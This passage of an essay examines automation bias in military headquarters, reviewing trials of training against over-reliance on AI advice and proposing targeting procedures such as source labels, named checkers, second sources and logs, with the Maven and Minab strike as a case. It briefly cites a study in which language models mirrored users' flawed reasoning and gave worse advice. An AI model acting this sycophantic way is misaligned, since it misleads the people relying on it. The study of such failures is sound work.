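In this example, the loss of accuracy is small while the link between corps and division works, since the corps is right 90 percent of the time and the careful division was right 92 percent. If the enemy jams the link, the division has to choose alone, and a staff that has stopped checking will pick the wrong site 20 percent of the time instead of 8.

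## Training proposed to calibrate trust

Training could, in principle, teach a staff that has stopped checking its software to start again. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. This includes commanders as well as analysts. But the clause doesn't say how to train them, and most of the controlled trials that could help to choose a method come from simulators, medicine and schools.

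### Teaching how models fail

The simplest proposal is a lesson on how a system produces its output, what mistakes it makes and how readily people accept them. It is aimed mainly at errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The best evidence for it is a trial that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA.

In the trial, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. An automated monitor announced events and told them how to respond. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong, while their gauges and map were always right.

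| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check instructions against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, but they still followed 43 percent of them. Telling students that they must check had no significant effect by itself, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. None of the measures tested reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Perhaps people remember the lesson when they see an odd instruction but have no cue to remember it when the monitor is silent.

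Other results are less encouraging. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time, and adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce over-reliance. General warnings may do harm. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image-classification experiments by its researchers Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

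People who take longer courses can also be misled by wrong AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison, and they might have done worse.

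Skitka's students may have benefited more from training because they had an always-accurate gauge next to every wrong instruction, so checking was easy once they remembered to do it. Someone solving a puzzle or treating a patient has to know enough to see that the advice is wrong. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good AI advice and rejecting bad advice (the correlation was 0.37). A lesson about automation bias might therefore be enough for an analyst who can check the advice against drone video, but a planner judging a river crossing might benefit more from a lesson about river crossings.

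*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the earlier research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either novices or experts. This is consistent with Skitka's trial, where training reduced the bias but much of it remained.

### Making models fail in training

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training before they use them in operations. Models learn from the past, they argue, and may fail unpredictably when an enemy does something new, so planners should see this happen when nothing is at stake. A related method is to plant unannounced errors in an exercise, which also lets instructors record who notices them.

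In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training works better than only hearing about them. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All heard that the aid might fail, and for about half of them it also missed two of ten faults during training.

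In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis. At the first missed fault, 80 percent of those who had only heard the warning failed to act in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. At the second, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Planting errors in training lets people learn this safely.

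But participants learned to guard only against the type of error they had experienced. About three-quarters accepted the wrong diagnosis, and those who had experienced missed alarms did no better. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. A headquarters would therefore need to plant several types of error in training, such as a launcher that the detector misses, a lorry that it labels as a launcher and a plan that requires more fuel than is available.

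About a fifth of the officers who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Instructors who recorded only whether officers opened the right files would have given this group full marks.

Bahner and colleagues tested people on the day they trained them, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. Models also change quickly, so this kind of training probably needs repeating with each major update. An officer who spent a week in 2025 learning how GPT-4o failed may now be watching for mistakes that newer models rarely make and missing others.

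Instructors must also decide how many errors to plant. If a fifth of the outputs in an exercise are wrong, officers may expect the same in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias, so instructors should at least reveal the real error rate afterwards. Revealing it may not be enough. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants thought the monitor's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed about four of its six wrong instructions.

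### Forming an estimate first

After a wargame in which a team anchored on a machine's early plan, Wilcox and Metcalf advised planners to think about a problem before giving it to the software. For example, an analyst could write down what the video shows before seeing the model's label, or a staff could sketch a course of action before asking the software for one.

Cognitive forcing functions are methods that make people think before they accept advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that these methods significantly reduce over-reliance but can increase under-reliance.

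A staff also has to be careful about showing its estimate to the model. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that language models gave worse advice to people whose initial answers were worse, apparently because the models mirrored the users' reasoning. Training in AI literacy and prompting reduced the mirroring but didn't end it. If a staff includes its own plan when it asks for a second opinion, the model may repeat the staff's reasoning. The staff would do better to leave its written estimate out of the prompt and compare it with the model's answer afterward.

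Writing an estimate takes time. Staff seem to have enough time to do it for a campaign plan, but an analyst with several hundred detections to review in a shift could write estimates for only a sample of them.

### Training commander and staff together

Balis and O'Neill argued in 2022 that future commanders must understand their artificial teammates well enough to work with them and to challenge them. A commander who trains with the staff and the tool can learn what no briefing on AI would cover, such as which officer really checks the video and which doubts the staff tend to drop before the evening update.

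Pairing people doesn't automatically reduce errors. In Skitka's trial, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Both members of a pair knew they were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to work through. This roughly resembles a command post at night, where the second person usually has another job. The pairs had only five minutes of practice, though, so a staff that rehearsed who checks what might do much better.

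The hardest thing for a junior officer to rehearse is objecting to a plan that the software recommends and the commander likes. *Leadership* (Huitt, 2025) counts disagreeing with superiors among the qualities that officers develop through experience. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) proposes that academies teach "cognitive red-teaming" to make contesting a recommendation a habit. Airlines have done something similar since the early 1980s through crew resource management, in which first officers practise challenging the captain and captains practise listening to them.

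Training commanders to respond well to objections matters as much as training staff to raise them, because a colonel's reaction to a captain's first objection will largely decide whether the captain objects again. Instructors could plant a flaw in an AI recommendation that only one junior officer has the information to see, then record whether the officer's objection reaches the commander and whether the plan changes.

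### What West Point teaches

Every West Point cadet, including those who study English, learns about military technology, principles of decision-making and the responsible use of both. According to Kahn and colleagues, the academy teaches cadets basic AI concepts and then applied skills, and all of them practise with AI tools. The theme of the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". The stated aim is "justified confidence", which is in effect calibrated trust.

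The cadets' opinions fit that aim. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while in the comparison group of young adults more agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. The cadets also followed a machine's wrong advice less than half as often as the young adults did.

None of this proves that the teaching worked. The two surveys were three years apart, and every cadet had received the teaching, so there were no untrained cadets for comparison. West Point also selects its students, and people who choose a military career may be harder to sway even before their first lesson. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

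The cadets' response to human advice is another reason for doubt. They changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did, whether the adviser was an AI or a human, so the cause of the difference probably wasn't specific to AI. It could have been general military training, confidence in their own eyesight (they did much better in the practice rounds) or temperament.

West Point could find this out fairly easily by giving the aircraft test to new cadets on arrival and again before they graduate. Better still, it could randomly assign cadets to take the AI lessons in the autumn or the spring, and test everyone in between.

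### Whether judgement decays

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that officers who defer to software in decision after decision will miss the practice they need to develop their own judgement, and may eventually lack the judgement to notice that the software is wrong. They start from what Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. They argue that this ability is partly talent but develops through education, experience and repeated independent judgement.

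A colonel who learned to plan without AI might lose some of that skill, but a few weeks of practice could probably restore it. A lieutenant who begins in 2026 might never learn to plan without AI, and nobody would find out until that lieutenant commanded a brigade.

There is little direct evidence on either. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong, but this measures deference rather than decay. The rate also varies widely between tasks, as the cadets' 8 percent shows. AInauten's news digest *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a more relevant MIT study, in which 67 people judged whether headlines and images were genuine. They were 21 percent more likely to be right with an AI assistant, but by the fourth week their unaided performance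 on new images had fallen by 15.3 percent. The digest is a second-hand summary, and spotting fake images is a very different task from manoeuvring a division.

Balis and O'Neill, by contrast, think that too many people still do military work that machines could do better and faster, while armed forces give too little thought to what humans should contribute. Autopilots are a good precedent. Long flights without them demanded constant attention, which caused dangerous fatigue, so automation made flying safer (*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*). Similarly, an operations officer who no longer spends the night formatting annexes may think more clearly about the enemy's intentions.

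The effort saved by automation may not go into judgement. In the first of Skitka's experiments, students with the automated monitor responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But they were no better at the other main task, keeping the aircraft on target, and found the work just as hard.

People can also learn from routine work. An officer who has calculated march times by hand for twenty plans will notice when software's timings are absurd. It seems sensible to let experienced staff hand such work to software but have lieutenants do it by hand first.

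Practice without the system is the most direct remedy for decay. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want an "analogue fallback", which would also help when the enemy jams the network. Wilcox and Metcalf tell users to stop and work unaided whenever AI begins to erode their understanding of the plan, but users may not notice when this happens. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students' sense of their own over-reliance correlated only modestly (0.36) with their actual over-reliance. A fixed schedule of unaided exercises would be safer, and scoring them each year would show whether anyone was getting worse.

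### Preparing senior commanders

Wilcox and Metcalf report that the US Army War College began adding more generative AI to its theatre-level wargames after its two exercises in July 2025. This reaches some officers before they become generals. The training that serving generals have had is less clear, but most of those commanding divisions in 2026 probably finished their last long course before ChatGPT appeared. The political declaration gives the US allies that endorsed it a common aim but no syllabus, and the training their officers receive may vary a great deal.

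Experience may partly protect senior commanders. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
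|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was bad, the experienced mammogram readers resisted it more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time. They could also see the mammogram itself, whereas a general usually has only a briefing.

Senior commanders, unlike analysts, can be tempted to use AI to make their subordinates' decisions, and they need training to resist this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI at work, argues that a person must be able to tell which decisions are theirs and which are someone else's, however confidently the AI offers to make them. In an exercise, software could recommend that a corps commander move a single company, a decision the commander should usually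 leave to the division.

### Whether training makes people reject good advice

Some training meant to reduce overreliance also makes people ignore correct advice. In Puppart and Aru's trial, the text about ChatGPT had this effect on students, according to a University of Warwick summary, and cognitive forcing can have it too. Skitka's report gives no figures on whether the trained students ignored more of the monitor's correct instructions, so the training may have had this effect even in that trial, which had the most favourable results.

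A two-hour workshop in a French school had a more hopeful result. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 science problems with suggested chatbot prompts, half of which left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of these poor prompts, while the others accepted 66.7 percent. Workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4 against 79.2 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The workshop was closer to practice than to a warning, because pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it and revised it. But which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

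The more accurate the system, the less wrongful rejection a headquarters can tolerate. Suppose training cuts the share of wrong recommendations that people follow from 64 to 43 percent, as Skitka's best version did. The table shows how much wrongful rejection would have to rise to cancel that benefit, if both kinds of mistake do equal harm.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Fewer wrong ones followed, per 1,000 | Rise in wrongful rejection that cancels this |
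|---|---|---|
| 50% | 104 | 20.8 percentage points |
| 80% | 42 | 5.2 points |
| 95% | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 99% | 2 | 0.2 points |

If following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might for a strike near houses, the figures in the last column are ten times as large. Even so, trials in which half the advice is wrong make this kind of training look more effective than it is, because real systems are usually right more often. The harm would also be hard to detect, since a trial would need about 8,000 correct recommendations in each group to show a rise in wrongful rejection from 5 to 6 percent.

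Training would do less damage if it helped people decide which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a display meant to help with this. All 72 doctors in the trial had AI training and received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others across all cases, with good and bad recommendations combined. A headquarters could copy the traffic light, but its officers would have to learn when the light was wrong.

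## Rules and procedures proposed for headquarters

People still followed many of the machine's mistaken recommendations after even the best training in these trials. Rules can change who may accept a recommendation and what that person must do first. They can also limit what superiors do, which training on automation bias doesn't address. Most of the support for such rules comes from argument and precedent, not from trials.

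### What the existing texts demand

The best-known American text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but most AI advice in a headquarters comes from other systems. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

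The directive's phrase about human judgement does not specify a minimum time, a second source or a rank. The directive also covers only weapon systems, so software that only ranks targets for an officer to approve seems to fall outside it.

The directive's 2023 wording may be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). It required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked how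 the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable. But in Small Wars Journal's summary, this accountability concerns censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not whether the software has identified a target correctly.

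A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the directive's phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, which would cover planning software. The bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

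The international texts are broader still. The political declaration that calls for training against automation bias is not legally binding and doesn't assign checks within a headquarters. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include accountability and traceability, and British policy since 2022 has called for clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems. Each headquarters would still have to turn these aims into procedures.

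The 2025 opinion of France's defence ethics committee, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, covers decision aids as well as weapons. The committee holds that responsibility can never rest with an AI system and that people must decide whether to accept a risk. Its 18 members advise the minister and the armed forces, so the opinion is not an order.

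### Marking where a claim came from

The false report about the Chinese ship circulated in a standard format that apparently hid the chatbot's role. A labelling rule would require the author to mark each claim that came from a model, name the model, list the documents behind the claim and state whether a person had opened them. The rule is meant to reduce blind delegation by letting the next reader see when nobody has opened the documents. Labelling a short report might take two minutes if the software tracks its sources, and far longer if the analyst has to reconstruct them.

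American intelligence agencies already expect analysts to describe the quality of their sources and the uncertainty in their judgements. The French committee wants documentation of each system's purpose, methods and training data. *Beyond Automation* (Zieliński, 2025) proposes layers of oversight that make decisions traceable. But a commander can't learn from a model's documentation which intercept a particular sentence is based on, so individual claims would still need labels.

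A general label such as "AI-assisted" would soon appear on nearly every document, and officers would stop noticing it. In Skitka's trial, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no significant effect. A rarer and more specific warning, such as "nobody has read the source", would probably work better. Labels could also make officers reject good intelligence, given the reluctance that *Black Box Warfare* found among Israeli personnel. Attaching the evidence to the label would help.

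### Naming who checks and who may accept

Three officers can each assume that another has watched the video. Writing a name beside each check removes that excuse and takes seconds, though the check may take much longer. The French committee recommends formal chains of responsibility for command, control and execution. It also wants clear duties for everyone from the people who label training data to the person who decides, so that they can fulfil their responsibilities.

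An officer with twenty seconds per target can sign for a check without having time to do it, and investigators can then use the signature only to identify whom to blame. The officer named as responsible for checking a recommendation therefore needs the authority to hold it until the check is finished.

A headquarters also has to settle which recommendations each level may accept. The French committee would limit every system to defined, tested uses and repeat the tests as the system changes. Nichols similarly wants commanders to qualify AI agents task by task, because the agents' abilities are so uneven. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An overall rating would hide this unevenness. A division's rules might look like the following invented scheme.

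| Recommendation | Who may accept it | Check required first |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a vehicle on the map | Analyst | Watch the video |
| Reroute a supply convoy | Battalion operations officer | Ask a unit on the route whether it is open |
| Strike a vehicle in open country | Brigade commander | A second person identifies the vehicle |
| Strike a building | Division commander | Recent evidence, from a separate source, of who uses it |
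| Board a foreign ship | Commander far above the division | Separate intelligence on the cargo, and political approval |

The scheme would restrain superiors as well as subordinates, because a corps commander could see that rerouting a convoy is the battalion's decision. It would add almost no time to small decisions, but grave ones may have to wait until a senior officer is available. American forces have long reserved strikes likely to kill many civilians for senior approval. Sorting decisions by how well a particular model has performed at the task would be a larger change. A fixed table would suit some battles badly, so the French committee recommends letting commanders vary the degree of automation with the circumstances.

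### Requiring a second source

A second source is useful only if it could have disagreed with the first. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately took responsibility for the decision.

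Everyone knew who was accountable, but that didn't prevent the mistake. The three reports also look less independent than they must have seemed at the time. The intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy, and the snipers and gunners may have confirmed only that somebody was moving. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision.

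Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, wants mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. A person who verifies a target by reading the same record the software used adds no new evidence. This mistake is easy to make now that Maven has replaced six to ten older systems, as Croxton reported. A rule should therefore require evidence from a separate source, such as a new drone pass or a call to someone who has seen the building. Getting it could take half an hour or several days. The 1991 Aegis manual contains a precedent, an instruction for sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that didn't reply.

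### What changed in Maven after Minab

The clearest case of a force changing its procedures followed the strike on the school in Minab. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir then made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a potential target before recommending it, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use.

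Central Command also added more open-source intelligence to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. These are the most promising measures, because a public map or a recent photograph can show that a military database is wrong, which re-reading the same entry cannot do.

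Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases itself, and some defence officials still worry that old intelligence will cause more deadly mistakes. The re-examination also gives officers a new output to trust. An analyst who sees "no inconsistencies found" may look less closely than one who sees no message, even if the software had no recent evidence to compare. The published accounts give no figures for how many bad targets the changes have caught or how many false alarms they have raised.

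### Recording acceptances as well as overrides

A log of every recommendation could show the model's version, the age of its data, which sources the officer opened and whether the officer accepted, changed or rejected the output. If the officer's part of each entry took 15 seconds, logging 340 targets a day would take officers 85 minutes in total. The French committee wants forces to record errors and the conditions in which they occurred. But a record of errors alone can't reveal blind delegation, because it omits careless acceptances that happened to be right.

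Officers should have to give the same kind of reason for accepting an AI recommendation as for rejecting it. If officers must give a written reason only to drop a target, a nervous captain has an incentive to pass bad recommendations up the chain of command.

Somalia shows what is lost without such records. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for claims that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the civilian death figures from the monitoring group Airwars.

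| | Two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third. These increases don't show that Maven was to blame, because shortly before it arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, but internal logs would allow that comparison.

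Logs are useful only if someone reviews them. Mackiewicz proposes after-action reports on where AI advice worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of any US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Since Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, pausing the whole system would have stopped most of the campaign. It would be easier for a commander to accept a pause limited to targets that rely on the same database as the strike that caused the harm, or on entries of a similar age.

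A log could also encourage superiors to interfere if they watched it live. A general who sees that a brigade has just rejected the software's advice may telephone to ask why. Giving the logs to reviewers after the operation, and not to the next higher headquarters during it, would keep most of the benefit of logging.

### Protecting objections and limiting intervention

The French committee wants officers to treat doubt about a system's output as legitimate. An operator or commander must be free to depart from that output because of experience, intuition or discussion with the staff, and a leader who is unsure should verify it where possible. This supports junior officers who object and commanders who listen to them.

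A headquarters could require any objection to an AI recommendation to stay attached until the recommendation reaches the person who decides. A major could answer a sergeant's objection but not delete it. An objection takes a minute to write, and the commander can overrule it in a sentence. This rule would not stop a resentful major from giving the sergeant a poor performance report, so the headquarters should also provide a confidential way to raise concerns outside the chain of command.

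The French committee's ninth principle, which addresses intervention from above, is that people at the level with the right grasp of the situation should make decisions and then report them to the higher authority. Because the report comes afterwards, the superior learns of the decision without having to approve it. But reports can multiply, as the officers in Iraq found, so a rule should also limit their length.

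A stricter rule might let a superior take over only if the decision exceeds the subordinate's authority, would break the law, or conflicts with vital information that the subordinate can't receive in time. A different answer from the superior's software would not be enough by itself. The corps would have to pass down the evidence behind that answer, and the division would decide what to do with it. Sending the evidence would take one call or message, and the rule would cover a case that Daniels's test leaves open.

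Orders to cease fire need an exception that lets anyone who sees that a strike is about to hit friendly troops or civilians halt it without first establishing whose decision it was. The strike group's delay while USS Gettysburg was firing on American jets shows the need for this exception. Halting is not always safe, since a targeted rocket launcher may fire in the meantime, but the person who stopped the strike can be asked to justify it afterwards.

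### Whether the checks would cost too much speed

Armed forces bought these systems largely for speed, and each check slows them down. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US Central Command, said that AI had turned work that took hours or days into seconds, and that a human always makes the final decision (Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*). On this view, a staff that spends an hour confirming each target gains nothing from the software, and the enemy's launchers will have moved by then.

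The objection holds for launchers but is much weaker for buildings. At 340 targets a day, half an hour of independent checking for each would take 170 hours, or about 14 people on twelve-hour shifts. That isn't many for a force with more than 100,000 Maven users, although experienced targeting officers and spare drones are scarcer. The delay matters mainly for targets that can escape. Staff can check a building days before a strike and again shortly beforehand.

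Checks on AI recommendations can depend on the stakes and on how long the target will stay in place. The French committee accepts that a commander facing a saturation attack may need automated tasks and reliable "reflex solutions". It wants testing to be proportionate to the benefits and risks, and the same principle could apply to checks in a headquarters.

Scaling checks to risk can fail when the target's record is wrong, as the Minab strike shows. A school that a database lists as a military facility looks like a low-risk target, so it would get the lighter check. A headquarters should therefore trigger the fuller check using factors that don't depend on the target's recorded use, such as the age of the entry or the presence of homes nearby.

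### One report through the procedures

Suppose a division is preparing strikes for the next morning, and an analyst asks a language model what a warehouse on the edge of a town contains. The model finds a two-year-old database entry that lists the building as a rocket store, and a report from last week of lorries arriving at night. It answers that the warehouse probably still holds rockets, but a charity now stores flour there. The analyst then has the model turn the answer into a standard report, which omits the word "probably".

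| Procedure | Catches the error if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A reader notices the age of the entry | The analyst leaves the label off |
| Named checker | The captain opens both documents and sees that the newer one doesn't mention rockets | The captain signs after reading the summary |
| Authority by type of decision | The division commander asks who uses the building now | The commander assumes the staff has asked |
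| Second source | A drone films people unloading sacks | The staff consults another screen that shows the same entry |
| Protected objection | A sergeant who has dealt with the charity objects, and the commander hears of it | The sergeant never sees the target list |
| Limit on intervention | The corps has the charity's location and passes it down | The corps has only the old entry |

These chances to catch the error are not independent. Without the label, the captain has less reason to open the documents and the commander less reason to ask about the building. The drone pass is the most reliable check because it works even if everyone before it was careless.

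Checking the label might take two minutes, the documents ten and the drone pass forty. An hour's delay hardly matters for a warehouse. If the model had also predicted that the rockets would leave at dawn, the drone pass would seem dispensable, even though that prediction came from the same model as the original claim about the rockets and needed the same check.

If the division drops the target, the log will show who rejected it and why. But the old entry will still be in the database, and unless somebody tells the people who maintain the database, the neighbouring division's software may recommend the warehouse the next day.
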